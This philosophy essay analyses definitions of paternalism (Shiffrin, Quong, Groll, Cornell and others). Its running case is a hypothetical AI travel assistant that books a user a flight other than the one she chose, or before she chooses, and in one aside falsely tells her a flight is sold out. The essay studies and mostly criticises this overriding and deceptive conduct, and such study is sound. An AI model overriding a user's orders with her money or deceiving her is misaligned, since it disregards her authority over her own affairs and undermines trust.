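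He also denies that the insult is unique to paternalism. It is a lack of what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people owe one another because of their status as moral agents. A burglar shows the same lack of respect when he steals someone's television. Care softens the insult, because a person who interferes with you for your own sake at least acknowledges that you matter. She also has a partial excuse if she gets it wrong, like a father who rushes to help a child who has become more independent than he realises.

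Fox describes a completely impartial utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to maximise total happiness, and who may well make someone happier without caring about him as an individual. An assistant that maximises its estimate of Mara's satisfaction may be similar. If it cares about nobody, then on Fox's account its booking, oddly, wasn't paternalistic, even though Mara has just as much reason to feel insulted and the assistant doesn't have the excuse of caring about her. Perhaps its designers' care could count instead, though they have never met her.

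Fox is probably right about ordinary usage, since few people would call the interrupter paternalistic. But his objection matters less for the flight, because the assistant booked it for Mara's benefit. We can therefore apply Shiffrin's definition without relying on the park ranger or the conference, or deciding whether a program can care about anyone.

### The four conditions and the flight

Versions A to D all meet the aim and subject conditions, because the assistant means to affect when Mara travels and is spending her money on her trip, for her benefit. The versions differ on the substitution and superiority conditions.

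Both of these hold in version B, where the assistant replaced Mara's conclusion with its own because it thought its forecast was the better guide.

Mara has made no decision in version C, but Shiffrin doesn't require the assistant to reverse one. In Begon's example, a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. Likewise, the assistant would have taken over Mara's decision even if she had been about to pick the morning flight herself. By stipulation, the assistant booked early because it expected her to choose badly, so the superiority condition is met.

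Version D is like the smoker who accepts his friend's offer. Mara asked the assistant to book what she would choose on reflection, so her own judgment still produces the result. The assistant may be better than she is at working out what she would want when calmer, but it makes the booking because she asked it to, not because it knows better.

In version A, where Mara says "arrange my trip", whether the assistant acted paternalistically depends on facts her request leaves out. She has to some extent asked the assistant to use its judgment, and as far as that request extends, it isn't substituting its judgment for hers. Superiority is harder to assess. The assistant might have picked the morning flight because it had to pick something and that flight seemed to suit her, or it might have expected her to want the late flight and decided that she shouldn't have it.

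### Whether the assistant uses Mara's judgment or its own

A designer could object that in B and C the assistant isn't substituting its own judgment, because it has no preferences about flights. It bases its forecast entirely on Mara's past choices and what she has said about money and sleep, so it is only carrying out her values more consistently than she does.

The woman who interrupted the questioner asked his own question, and she may have expressed it more faithfully than he could. Shiffrin still thinks she insulted him, because she took over the asking. If he had turned to her and said "you put it better than I do", he would have had nothing to complain about. An assistant with a perfect model of Mara's values could likewise leave them unchanged and still take over her choosing, which is why Shiffrin's definition mentions agency as well as judgment.

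People who don't share Shiffrin's intuition about the conference can reach a similar conclusion from Kant. Fahmy considers Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013), which defends making people do what they would want if fully informed and fully rational. Conly asks why it should be more respectful to stand by while people defeat their own purposes. Fahmy answers that adults have authority over their ends, and over the means to them, because of their status as moral agents, a status that doesn't depend on perfect reasoning. Bypassing someone's agency to advance her own goals uses her merely as a means to them. So the objection remains "even when the paternalist knows better what the agent really wants".

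This may not persuade someone who values choice only because people usually know their own goals best. They have little reason to defend Mara's choice once the assistant knows her goals better. But even on that view, the designer has overstated how much of the forecast is Mara's. She supplied the evidence, but somebody else decided how to get from the Mara who wants to save money to the calm, well-informed Mara who would rather sleep.

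Modelling Mara's values isn't objectionable in itself. In version A the assistant can hardly avoid using a model, because she told it so little. But suppose it expects the idealized Mara to choose the morning flight and the real Mara to choose the other. If it books the morning flight, it overrules a choice the real Mara hasn't made yet, and version A becomes very like version C. If it books the flight it expects her to pick, it carries out her judgment as well as it can. It could also ask her, and answering would probably take her no longer than cancelling.

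## Quong: acting on a negative judgment of someone's abilities

In *Liberalism without Perfection*, Quong defines paternalism by two conditions, one about what the paternalist is trying to do for someone and the other about what she thinks of that person's abilities. His definition doesn't rely on Shiffrin's spheres of legitimate agency.

### The two conditions

On Quong's definition, which Begon quotes in full, A acts paternalistically towards B when two conditions hold:

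1. Aim: A is trying to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in some decision or situation that B faces.
2. Judgment: A acts because of a negative judgment of B's ability to decide rightly, or to handle the situation in a way that effectively advances those things, assuming that B has the relevant information.

Neither condition mentions liberty, rights or consent. In *Exploring Ways to Justify Paternalism*, Koenig (2012) illustrates this with John, who has to study for an exam. His mother screens his phone calls so that no friend can tempt him to go out. John had no plans to go out and doesn't generally mind her checking who is calling, so she has hardly restricted his liberty or broken a moral rule. Under the definition, her behaviour is paternalistic because she doubts, rightly or wrongly, that he could resist an invitation.

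The negative judgment needn't be A's only reason. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong says that a paternalist acts on such a judgment "at least in part". Koenig gives the example of a government that registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, partly to shorten waiting lists and partly because people who want to donate never get round to registering. The second reason makes the policy paternalistic to some extent, however good the first one is.

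Quong's wording seems better here than Dworkin's "only", because what a company does should still count as paternalism even if the company makes money from it.

### Weak wills, strong emotions and missing facts

Quong drops Shiffrin's superiority condition and requires only that the paternalist think badly of the other person's ability. Suppose a man pays a dealer to stop offering drugs to his friend. (Koenig uses a similar case to show that paternalists can work through a third party.) The man may know that he would buy the drugs himself if the dealer called him, and so not believe that his will is stronger than his friend's. He is still acting on a judgment that his friend won't be able to say no.

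Shiffrin's definition could probably cover this man, since he is at least better placed than his friend to deal with the dealer, much as the person who hid the cigarettes had the advantage of not craving one. The two definitions differ more clearly when someone thinks she is better at something without thinking the other person is bad at it. A travel agent might believe that Mara chooses flights well and that she herself chooses them slightly better. If the agent replaced Mara's choice for that reason, she would meet Shiffrin's superiority condition, but it is doubtful that she would have judged Mara's ability negatively. Quong could reply that the agent must have expected Mara to get this particular flight wrong. But if every expected mistake counts as a lack of ability, the word "ability" adds little to Quong's definition.

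The abilities Quong has in mind are practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotion. Mara might miscalculate the cost, give in to a lie-in, or book whatever leaves soonest because she has just had a row with her sister. Parents step in for all of these reasons. A definition that mentioned only reasoning would leave out John's mother, who agrees with him that he should study and doesn't object to how he reached that conclusion.

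Quong holds that if someone blamelessly lacks a relevant fact, believing that she lacks it doesn't involve a negative judgment of her, and acting on that belief isn't paternalistic. A person can reason well, keep her resolutions and stay calm without knowing that a road is closed. Giving a stranger directions to the subway is therefore not paternalistic on Quong's account, though Thaler's usage counts it as such. Begon adds that this exemption presumably doesn't apply when the ignorance is the person's own fault, since negligence does reflect on her abilities.

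### An argument against subsidies

Quong needed the definition for an argument in political philosophy. Perfectionists hold that the state may promote some ways of life because they are more valuable than others. Liberal perfectionists, such as Joseph Raz, the best known of them, would let the state coerce people only to prevent harm, but encourage worthwhile pursuits through subsidies and taxes. They think this promotes good lives without the paternalism of older, harsher regimes.

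Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, sets out Quong's objection, which starts from the question of why the state needs to do anything. If every citizen already has a fair share of rights and resources, and art galleries are as valuable as perfectionists think, people could pay to visit them without any help. A perfectionist might answer that people don't recognise what is valuable, or that they do but are too weak-willed to pursue it. Either answer is a negative judgment of their ability to advance their own good.

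Quong's definition of paternalism had to cover acts that coerce nobody. If paternalism required coercion, the perfectionist could reply that a subsidy forces nobody to visit a gallery. One could call a subsidy indirectly coercive because taxes pay for it, but Quong doesn't rely on this. In the interview he imagines a government that hypnotises people so that they never even consider watching a Michael Bay film. He thinks this would be profoundly illiberal even though it would threaten no one.

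Perfectionists can accept the definition and look for policies it doesn't cover. Public goods are the obvious candidates, because markets undersupply them even when everybody chooses rationally. Quong thinks such cases are rare. The philosopher Matthew Kramer, whose arguments Billingham discusses, suggests a free festival that builds fellowship among citizens, which it couldn't do if they attended as paying customers. A government could fund this festival without doubting anyone's judgment. But it would be paternalistic to fund it because too few people would otherwise make time for an enjoyable day out.

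### Does the definition count too much?

Quong built his definition for one argument, so it should be tested on other cases. Billingham borrows an example from Quong in which a man has a conference paper to finish. His girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it that day, because she thinks he will otherwise watch football. Quong counts her offer as paternalistic. By the same reasoning, a friend's offer of £50 to Mara for taking the morning flight is paternalistic if the friend makes it because she expects Mara to choose badly. Mara still weighs the options herself, but for Quong, whether the offer is paternalistic depends on why the friend made it.

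Kramer objects to the definition's reference to ability, arguing that subsidies respond to people's dispositions. A shopkeeper who sets a price also judges what people are disposed to buy, and nobody accuses her of paternalism. He adds that incentives work only because people can reason about their own good. Billingham replies that Quong uses "capacity" to mean much the same as Kramer's "disposition", and that the shopkeeper isn't a paternalist because she sets her prices for her own benefit.

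This reply preserves the definition but makes it harder for Quong to explain what is wrong with paternalism. Billingham admits that the man with the conference paper surely has the capacity to pursue his own good and merely tends to give in to football. Quong needs to say something like that the man's girlfriend has treated him as someone who can't run his own life, which is harder to say if she has judged only his tendencies.

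### The second moral power

Quong's explanation comes from John Rawls, who held that citizens have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. A paternalist treats an adult as if she lacked the second power, at least for the moment. Quong thinks this is inconsistent with her status as a free and equal person, and therefore presumptively wrong.

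Quong says in the interview that strong enough reasons can defeat the presumption, and that it doesn't apply to young children or to people with very serious mental disabilities, who do lack the effective ability to pursue a plan of life.

We can understand the offence to someone's status in two ways. On the comparative version, A trusts her own powers but not B's, and so ranks B below herself. On the non-comparative version, A demeans B by treating her, an adult, as unable to pursue her own good, whatever A thinks of herself. The man who paid the dealer has no higher opinion of himself than of his friend, so his act is an offence only on the non-comparative version. That version also fits Quong's definition better, since "negative" doesn't imply a comparison.

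The non-comparative version is easier to apply to software too. An assistant has no life plan of its own to pursue well or badly, so it is odd to say that it ranks itself above Mara. Its designers might not do so either, if they let it override their own bookings in the same way. Mara could still complain that it treated her as unable to choose a flight. (Whether she would have a complaint if the evidence supported that judgment is a separate question.)

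Some perfectionists accept Quong's definition but reject his account of what makes paternalism wrong. Chris Mills, as Billingham reports, points out that this account depends on Rawls's view of citizens. Someone who thinks that autonomy is what deserves respect may see nothing wrong with paternalism that protects it. Quong objects that this view permits some paternalism and gives autonomy more weight than many reasonable people would. Mills replies that these are objections only for someone who already agrees with Quong that all paternalism is presumptively wrong and that political principles must avoid controversial ideas of the good life. Mills seems right, so one can use Quong's definition to decide whether the assistant was paternalistic and still disagree with him about whether that was wrong.

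Quong also has an argument that doesn't depend on a negative judgment. According to Raz, someone normally has authority over you if you would act more successfully on the reasons that apply to you by following her directives than by deciding for yourself. Quong thinks this is too broad. Perhaps you have most reason to stop watching repeats of a sitcom and learn chess, and would be more likely to do it if you treated your aunt's directives as binding. It doesn't follow that your aunt has any authority over your evenings. Similarly, Mara's assistant wouldn't gain authority over her travel by forecasting well.

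### Volberg's objection

In *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, Volberg (2015) objects that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is prima facie wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. People constantly help each other because they doubt each other's abilities. They ring a friend on the morning of an interview in case he oversleeps, or keep the biscuits out of reach of a husband who is dieting. Quong's definition depends on motives, which are often hidden, so nobody could find all these acts, let alone prevent them.

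Quong's best defence is probably to reject the duty to minimise paternalism everywhere, which doesn't follow from a duty not to treat people paternalistically. Small lies and broken promises are also prima facie wrong and extremely common, and a general duty to reduce them would be just as exhausting. So the impossible demand comes from Volberg's second assumption, and would arise for almost any common wrong. Quong can add that his definition covers only acts, so John's mother isn't being paternalistic if she doubts him but lets his phone ring.

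The defence still leaves the morning phone call presumptively wrong, which is a smaller problem. Sheintul's complaint about Groll's treatment of ordinary kindness applies here too. Quong can say the presumption is very weak when so little is at stake, but then it is also fairly weak for a flight that Mara can cancel in a minute.

### Differences from Shiffrin

Quong's aim condition excludes Shiffrin's cases of the park ranger and the conference questioner, and most people will welcome that. But suppose the assistant had booked the morning flight so that Mara's sister wouldn't have to pick her up at midnight, because it thought Mara was bad at considering other people. Shiffrin could call that paternalistic, as she does with the ranger, but Quong couldn't, even though Mara would have much the same grievance.

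Version D, in which Mara asked for a booking based on what she would choose on reflection, is harder to classify under Quong's account than under Shiffrin's, because Quong's two conditions don't mention requests. Mara may have asked because she doubts her own patience with timetables. The booking falls outside his definition of paternalism only if the assistant made it because she asked, and not because it shared her doubts.

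### The flight and the last train

In version E, where Mara doesn't know that she would miss the last train, the assistant is trying to benefit her, so the aim condition holds. To apply the judgment condition, we have to imagine that she does know. If the assistant expects that she would then choose the morning flight without help, it has made no negative judgment of her abilities, and its booking isn't paternalistic. She can still complain that it disobeyed her, but that is a different complaint from paternalism.

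Shiffrin's definition has no such exemption. The assistant replaced Mara's decision about her own trip because it thought its judgment was better, so Shiffrin would apparently call the booking paternalistic, unless knowing one more fact doesn't count as having better judgment.

The exemption is narrower than it looks, though, because the assistant could have told Mara about the train. Begon retells Mill's example of a man about to cross a rotten bridge. Stopping him to make sure he knows the state of the bridge surely isn't paternalistic. Mara's assistant acted first and told her afterwards, which is more like buying the man a ferry ticket before mentioning the bridge.

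The assistant needs a reason for doing things in that order. Perhaps it had no time to wait, because Mara was asleep and the morning flight was about to sell out. But perhaps it expected her to read the message, decide that she could doze in the arrivals hall until the trains started again, and keep the late flight. In that case it doubted that she would decide well even with the relevant information, and the booking was paternalistic.

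It also matters why Mara didn't know. If the railway changed its timetable that afternoon, she wasn't at fault. But if the last train has left at the same time for ten years and the assistant acted because she never checks, it was judging her to be careless, and the exemption may not apply.

A designer could test which reason the assistant acted on by having Mara reply that she had known about the train all along. If the assistant made the booking only because it thought she was missing a fact, it should put her back on the late flight.

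## Does acting on idealized preferences imply that a person is incompetent?

When an assistant acts on what someone would want if she were calmer and better informed, it seems to assume that she isn't calm or informed enough already. If that is so, Quong's objection applies to the whole method, however polite the software and however good its forecasts. The argument goes like this:

1. Idealized preferences lead an assistant to depart from a person's actual choices only when it expects the two to diverge.
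2. To expect them to diverge is to expect a failure of knowledge, reasoning or will.
3. To act on that expectation is to act on a negative judgment of the person.
4. So an assistant that departs from someone's actual choices for the sake of her idealized preferences is paternalistic, on any account that defines paternalism by such a judgment.

Cholbi's description of paternalists gives the argument some support. They expect the other person to defeat her own aims, or to miss ends that she would pursue if she were "more reflective or knowledgeable". Such ends are very close to what Harsanyi calls true preferences. Harsanyi wanted to correct for the gap between people's actual and true preferences out of respect for their own standards, and Cholbi's paternalist thinks she has found the same gap in the other person.

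### Forecasts that don't expect a mistake

If the calm Mara and the real Mara want the same flight, it makes no difference which of them the assistant consults. But the first premise is about what the assistant expects, and it can act on an idealized preference without expecting anything about the real Mara's choice. She asked for a trip, and reading the listings would take her ten minutes, so the assistant works out which flight best fits her standards and buys it. She might have chosen differently, but the assistant never compared its choice with a forecast of hers, so that wasn't its reason for acting.

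An idealized preference can even serve as the forecast. It is often easier to work out what a sensible person would do than to guess which mistake a careless one would make. Someone watching a strong chess player predicts her next move by looking for the best move, which is hardly an insult to the player. In the same way, an assistant that knows how Mara feels about money and sleep might assume that she would choose well, and book accordingly. (Some models of human choice express this assumption as a high value of the rationality parameter, a number for how reliably someone's choices track her preferences.)

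New evidence would show whether the assistant was estimating Mara's choice or correcting it. Suppose that, just before paying, it finds a message from Mara telling a friend she will probably take the late flight. If it was imagining a calm Mara to predict what the real Mara would choose, it should now buy the late flight, because its guess was wrong. If it buys the morning flight anyway, it must think something is wrong with Mara's choice.

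So the first premise is true of corrections but not of estimates. But Harsanyi introduced true preferences to set some manifest preferences aside, and anyone who wants to use idealized preferences for that purpose still has to answer the rest of the argument.

### Falling short of an ideal

The second premise includes failures of knowledge, but Quong exempts blameless ignorance. So if Mara's choice differs from her idealized preferences only because she lacks a fact, the difference doesn't reflect on her abilities. The premise could be limited to failures of reasoning and will, but even then, a person's choices can differ from her idealized preferences without any failure on her part.

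Nobody books a flight with the complete information and greatest possible care that Harsanyi's standard requires. Suppose Mara spends two minutes on the listings and picks the cheapest flight, when an hour's thought would have led her to the morning one. If the improvement is worth less to her than the hour, she was right to stop after two minutes. The assistant can do the hour's thinking with almost no effort, which is a good reason to offer her the result, and offering it isn't a criticism of her for not reaching it herself.

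Other people dislike careful deliberation and would rather not choose more calmly. Begon quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who observes that a person's settled values may include "a disposition to impetuous decision-making". If Mara enjoys booking on a whim, the calm Mara lacks a trait that the actual Mara doesn't want to lose. One could answer that a properly idealized Mara would still book on a whim, but that brings back Gabriel's problem of who decides which of her habits count as errors.

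Competence also normally means meeting a threshold, so a driver can be competent even though she would drive better after more sleep. Feinberg's conditions for a fully voluntary choice include knowing the relevant facts, reasoning soundly and being in an undisturbed emotional state. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree because few decisions meet all the conditions. As Begon says, if competence meant meeting all of them, we would all be incompetent some of the time, and we still wouldn't want people to interfere each time.

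Acting on idealized preferences doesn't strictly imply that anyone is incompetent, but the assistant may still be acting paternalistically. The third premise requires only a negative judgment, which can be much milder than a judgment of incompetence. In one of Cholbi's examples, a financial expert could act paternalistically towards someone who is competent with money, simply because the expert is better with it.

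### Mistakes that everyone makes

Supposing that someone is wrong about what is best for her can be a mild negative judgment. It implies that her rationality is imperfect, not that she is stupid. Peter de Marneffe, whom Cornell quotes, writes that "errors in practical judgment are normal". A person can make a bad choice without lacking the ability to choose, just as a pianist can play a wrong note and still be able to play the piano.

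Quong's definition concerns a particular situation, so a momentary doubt may be enough to save the third premise. But then it is no longer obvious why acting on such an ordinary expectation would demean anyone.

The judgment seems milder still when, as with Hausman's handrails, it is about people in general. A legislature that requires seat belts doesn't judge any particular driver, and Cornell suggests that citizens whose government generally respects their autonomy can see the law as recognizing failings they all share. The judgment seems harsher when it singles someone out. In George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, Edward Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife Dorothea on the condition that she doesn't marry Will Ladislaw. He could have left her nothing, and Cornell thinks a general condition might not have insulted her, but naming Ladislaw made it a deep injury.

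Suppose the designers of Mara's assistant believe that nearly all travellers, themselves included, underestimate how tired a late flight will make them. They could put a notice on the booking page for every customer. But an assistant that has studied Mara's habits might tell her that she herself is always irritable after landing at midnight. This message is probably more accurate than the notice, but Mara would certainly find it harder to take as a comment about people in general.

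Quong thinks that detailed knowledge of a person makes paternalism easier to justify, because a friend can tell whether she needs help while a state has to treat everyone alike. But *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers users' motivations from their interactions, warns that people may feel uncomfortable with how much it can tell about them, especially when its insights sound critical or judgmental. Friends also get to know each other, whereas Mara's assistant learns her weaknesses and she learns nothing comparable about it.

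Designers therefore can't fully combine the two defences. A forecast that fits Mara more closely gives better reason to trust it, but also makes it less plausible that the assistant was only allowing for human error in general.

### Whether a true belief can wrong anyone

Suppose Mara has taken six late flights and complained after every one. The assistant has good evidence that she would regret a seventh, and it is hard to see how believing this could wrong her. We normally expect people to believe what the evidence supports, so a duty not to notice the pattern would be strange.

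For Quong, the offence is to Mara's status as a free and equal person. But people have that status whether they choose well or badly, so it isn't clear how a low opinion of the way Mara picks flights could deny it. Such an opinion could more easily damage her social standing, meaning how other people regard her. She loses little standing if the assistant explains itself only to her, but she could lose a good deal if it copies in her manager.

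Cornell replies that a true judgment can still be an insult, as when a stranger announces that you are overweight. Respecting people sometimes means looking past their failings, or at least not declaring them in public. He also thinks that people can be too proud. If a friend gives him a CD of music he claims to dislike and says he will enjoy it, he should be willing to consider that he has misjudged it. On his view, whether a true judgment is insulting depends on the context.

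Another reply locates the wrong in acting on the belief rather than in holding it. Begon considers the idea that a person's autonomy gives others an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good they are. A juror may find inadmissible evidence entirely convincing and still be forbidden to base a conviction on it. Likewise, the assistant could know that Mara will regret the late flight and still be wrong to buy another for that reason. Cholbi similarly argues that respecting people as rational agents requires deferring to them even when they reason imperfectly.

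This reply has the advantage that nobody needs to pretend Mara chooses better than she does. But it also makes the negative judgment less important, because if the assistant should have deferred to her, it should have done so whether or not it thought badly of her choice.

Philosophers who locate the wrong of paternalism in the paternalist's belief about the other person's agency can take one of two positions. On the Robust View, that belief is always disrespectful, so there is always a reason against paternalism, though other considerations may outweigh it. On the Less Robust View, the belief need not be disrespectful, but there is a reason against paternalism whenever it is. The six late flights are a problem for the Robust View but not for the Less Robust View, which also allows that paternalism without a disrespectful belief could be wrong for some other reason, such as deceit. On a stronger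 view, paternalism is wrong only when the belief is disrespectful, so an assistant with good evidence and a modest opinion of itself could overrule Mara any number of times without doing wrong.

Such a belief can be disrespectful, most familiarly because it rests on poor evidence. For example, the assistant might doubt Mara's choice because she is seventy rather than because of anything she has done. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) argues that discriminatory paternalism is disrespectful, even when it benefits the people it targets, because it selectively neglects or denies their moral power over their own good.

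A belief can also go beyond its evidence. Six regretted flights are some evidence about how Mara finds late flights, but very little about whether she can plan a journey. Cornell similarly thinks that you can claim to have less of a sweet tooth than someone else and still treat her as an equal, but that you can't if you claim wholesale superiority. Even a well-founded belief can become disrespectful if its holder won't listen. If Mara explains that she regretted those flights only because she was working early shifts at the time, an assistant that carries on as before is no longer relying on good evidence.

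### Whose judgment a program acts on

A disrespectful belief has to be held by someone or something. When Mara's assistant books the flight, the system or the people who designed it might hold that belief, or no one might.

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that an app that learns from people's data how to change their habits can itself be the paternalist. He accepts that software has no intentions and no concept of anyone's good, but such an app pursues a goal and behaves as if it had a notion of what is good for the user. Kühler thinks Dworkin's definition of paternalism needs only a slight revision to cover it. He also denies that installing an app amounts to consenting to every influence it has, such as quietly leaving certain foods out of its suggestions.

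Kühler responds to the objection that the real paternalist is whoever makes people use the app, such as a health insurer, with the example of parents who tell an older child to watch over a younger one. The parents may be the ultimate paternalists, but the older child who decides when to step in is one too. The analogy shows that delegating a task can create a second paternalist, but not that the second one can lack a mind, because the older child has opinions about her little brother. Still, a program can contain something that functions like an opinion. If the assistant calculates how likely Mara is to choose badly, and books the morning flight because that likelihood is high, it acts as if it had judged her. If it never makes such a calculation, it lacks even this equivalent of an opinion.

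In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho also allows that machines could act paternalistically without being persons. Ho separates motivating reasons, which are in an agent's mind, from normative reasons, which count for or against an act whatever the agent was thinking. There can therefore be good reasons against what a robot does even if it has no motives.

But Ho thinks humans have some reasons for paternalism that robots lack. In his example, Jane falls on the stairs and says she can get up by herself, but Charlie, a stranger, helps her anyway. People expect goodwill from one another, and Ho thinks this gives Charlie some reason to help. A robot doesn't take part in such relationships, so it doesn't have that reason. If Ho is right, a friend who rebooked Mara's flight would have slightly more justification than an assistant that did the same. The difference seems too small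 to justify spending someone else's money.

The program's designers believe that users in general sometimes choose badly, which insults hardly anyone, and they have never heard of Mara. The program predicts that Mara in particular will choose badly, but it may not have beliefs at all. So perhaps nobody holds the judgment that she would resent.

Cornell's account avoids this difficulty, which also arises for laws because there may be no single intention behind them. Some legislators may vote for a helmet law to protect motorcyclists, others to save on health care, and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money. Cornell therefore defines paternalism by what an action expresses. A's action is paternalistic towards B if and only if it provides B with some benefit and implicitly expresses the claim that A knows better than B what will benefit B.

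An act can imply that a person is incompetent even if nobody intends it to. Cornell imagines a father who buys his adult daughter a business suit, expecting her to like it, though she doesn't want to work in an office. He isn't trying to overrule her, but Cornell thinks she could fairly call the present paternalistic. Cholbi also allows for unintended paternalism, but defines it by the paternalist's attitudes, which someone must therefore have.

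Cornell works out what an action expresses by asking how one could justify it, whatever the real motive was. If Sally doesn't return a call, she may seem uninterested until we hear that she was having her wisdom teeth out. A government that moves the clocks forward for the summer needn't think that anybody chooses badly, because most people can't change their working hours on their own. But Cornell doesn't think that pointing to the cost of health care cancels a helmet law's implication that motorcyclists will make bad choices.

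This test suits software well because it doesn't require guessing what a program thinks. It also limits what a company can achieve by rewriting its messages, since no wording will help if the booking has no respectful justification. The wording of Mara's confirmation still matters because, as *Behavior Latticing* notes, AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgments behind it.

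What a paternalistic act expresses also depends on context. Cornell partly excuses a husband who drags his wife off to go sailing, on the grounds that a good marriage expresses respect in many other ways. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, deny that what paternalism expresses can show that it is less wrong between intimates. Mara's assistant has no such relationship with her anyway. But its record might count in its favor, since departing from her orders once after faithfully following a hundred suggests less distrust than constantly second-guessing her.

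The expressive account has more trouble with hidden interference. Suppose the assistant had told Mara, falsely, that the late flight was sold out. She would hear nothing insulting, and might even be grateful, but the assistant would have treated her worse. Cornell could say that the booking still expresses distrust, because its meaning depends on the available justifications, not on what she knows. Cholbi explains this more simply. He thinks paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, not the other way round, so the assistant intrudes on Mara's agency even if she never finds out. When the assistant tells Mara what it has done, as it does in all five versions, the two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion.

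Recent work on AI treats paternalism as a real possibility. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a standard under which AI assistance should expand people's effective opportunities without being paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. It also asks who is owed accountability when such a system fails. Whoever is responsible for the assistant can owe Mara an explanation even if nobody at the company has had an opinion about her.

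### The judgment behind each booking

Version A requires no negative judgment of Mara. She left the choice of flight open, so the assistant can use what she would choose when calm as its best guess at what she actually wants.

Version E doesn't require a negative judgment either, as long as the assistant expects Mara would change her mind if she knew about the last train. On Cornell's test, the missed train is a non-insulting justification, though it better justifies telling her about the train than buying the ticket.

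In version B, Mara knew when the flight landed and how she would travel from there, so missing information can't explain her booking. The assistant must think that she weighed money against sleep badly, gave in to a temptation she would rather resist, or cares about things she wouldn't care about on reflection. These are all negative judgments, but they can be narrow. For example, the assistant might think only that she was in a hurry that afternoon.

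Version C requires a broader judgment, even though the assistant overrides nothing Mara has said. She has not decided anything yet, so the assistant must base its expectation that she will choose badly on her past, on people like her, or on people in general. The six regretted flights might justify that expectation. But they would equally justify a reminder when she opened the booking page, so an assistant that buys the ticket to keep her from choosing must also doubt that she would heed one.

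## When a person's will settles the matter

An assistant could do exactly what Mara ordered, because she ordered it, and still treat her paternalistically. Suppose that in version B it considers her order for the late flight, decides that getting her own way would do her more good than a night's sleep, and buys the late seat. She gets the flight she asked for, but the assistant treated her order as one more fact about what would be good for her, and it would have bought the other seat if it had decided that sleep would do her more good. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that obeying a competent person in this way fails to respect her will.

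### Two patients who refuse a feeding tube

Groll's main example is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the surgery carries little risk and would help him a great deal, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Since he is competent, his doctor shouldn't operate, though she may try to change his mind.

Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. But he is confused about where he is, has a poor grasp of the risks and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make decisions like this, so a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose she decides against the tube because Carl so clearly doesn't want it.

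Bob and Carl each need a tube but won't get one because they insist they don't want it. Groll thinks their refusals prevail for different reasons. Bob's will is structurally decisive, which means it settles what the doctor should do without her weighing his good against it. Carl's will is only substantively decisive (Groll's word is "substantially"). It prevails because it outweighs everything else that bears on his good. Forcing surgery on him might do more harm than the tube would do good. Groll also thinks that shaping his own life may be part of what makes Carl's life go well, even though he isn't competent to make medical decisions.

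Suppose that Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. She counts his wish as part of his good, concludes that it makes surgery the worse option for him, and tells him, "I have decided that you should not have surgery". Bob could fairly reply that the decision was never hers. So Groll proposes that A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for the sake of B's good but doesn't treat B's will as structurally decisive in determining what to do. Most definitions don't cover this doctor, because they require the paternalist to act against the other person's will.

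Harsanyi's sum for the value of free choice makes Mara's will substantively decisive at best. A late flight she chose herself scored 11, and a morning flight scored 10. If an important meeting the next day raised the morning flight to 12, an assistant relying on the sum would overrule her. An assistant that treated her order as structurally decisive might remind her of the meeting but would still book the late flight.

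### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Groll's distinction draws on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, like the juror's reason to disregard inadmissible evidence. Such a reason isn't weighed against the reasons it excludes, so their strength makes no difference. Bob's refusal gives his doctor both a reason not to operate and a reason not to act on the fact that the tube would be good for him.

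The exclusion has limits. If Bob had demanded the surgery, the doctor might have had legitimate reasons to decline that had nothing to do with him, but she couldn't have declined merely because she thought it would be bad for him. Similarly, Mara's order means the assistant can't change the booking to protect her sleep, but it can still hold the payment because someone may have stolen her card.

Groll contrasts this kind of authority with authority about facts. If you know that a claim is false, an expert asserting it gives you no further reason to believe it. But you can still have reason to comply with a demand that you know will do no good. If an assistant gave Mara's order less weight as it became surer that she was wrong, it would be treating the order as a claim about flights.

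Philosophers disagree about where such authority comes from. Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's account creates authority where there is none. He thinks a demand can exclude other reasons only if the person making it already has the authority to make it. Quong similarly objects that your aunt doesn't acquire authority over your evenings by knowing what would improve them. The disagreement matters little for Mara, who has authority over her own trip on both Raz's view and Darwall's.

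### Acting before anyone can refuse

Definitions of paternalism that require acting against someone's will also seem to miss cases where the person doesn't yet have a view. Groll imagines that Bob's doctor never mentions the tube and operates without his knowledge. She hasn't gone against his wishes, because he has none about the tube, but not telling him hardly clears her of the charge of paternalism.

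Begon's doctor operates before the patient can wake and refuse. This is paternalistic, even if the patient would have agreed, because the doctor made sure that the patient's answer wouldn't count. When the patient would have agreed, the operation goes against neither his actual nor his hypothetical will. The definition would therefore miss this case even if it were amended to cover acts that go against what the person would have said.

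Groll describes a milder case of accidental agreement. Ernest is in debt and wants his friend Sabina to help, but hasn't asked her yet. She pays the debt down without considering whether he would want her to. Groll admits that some people will see only a paternalistic attitude here, since Ernest gets what he wanted. Begon's case is stronger because the doctor thought about what the patient might say and for that reason acted first. The assistant does the same in version C.

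University Hospital Southampton's *The ear the tube and the testis* describes a Mrs Murray, whose obstetrician found fibroids during a difficult caesarean. He thought another pregnancy would be very risky, so he tied her fallopian tubes then and there. A court agreed with her that he shouldn't have done this without her consent. Her life wasn't in danger, and he could have planned a separate operation if she chose.

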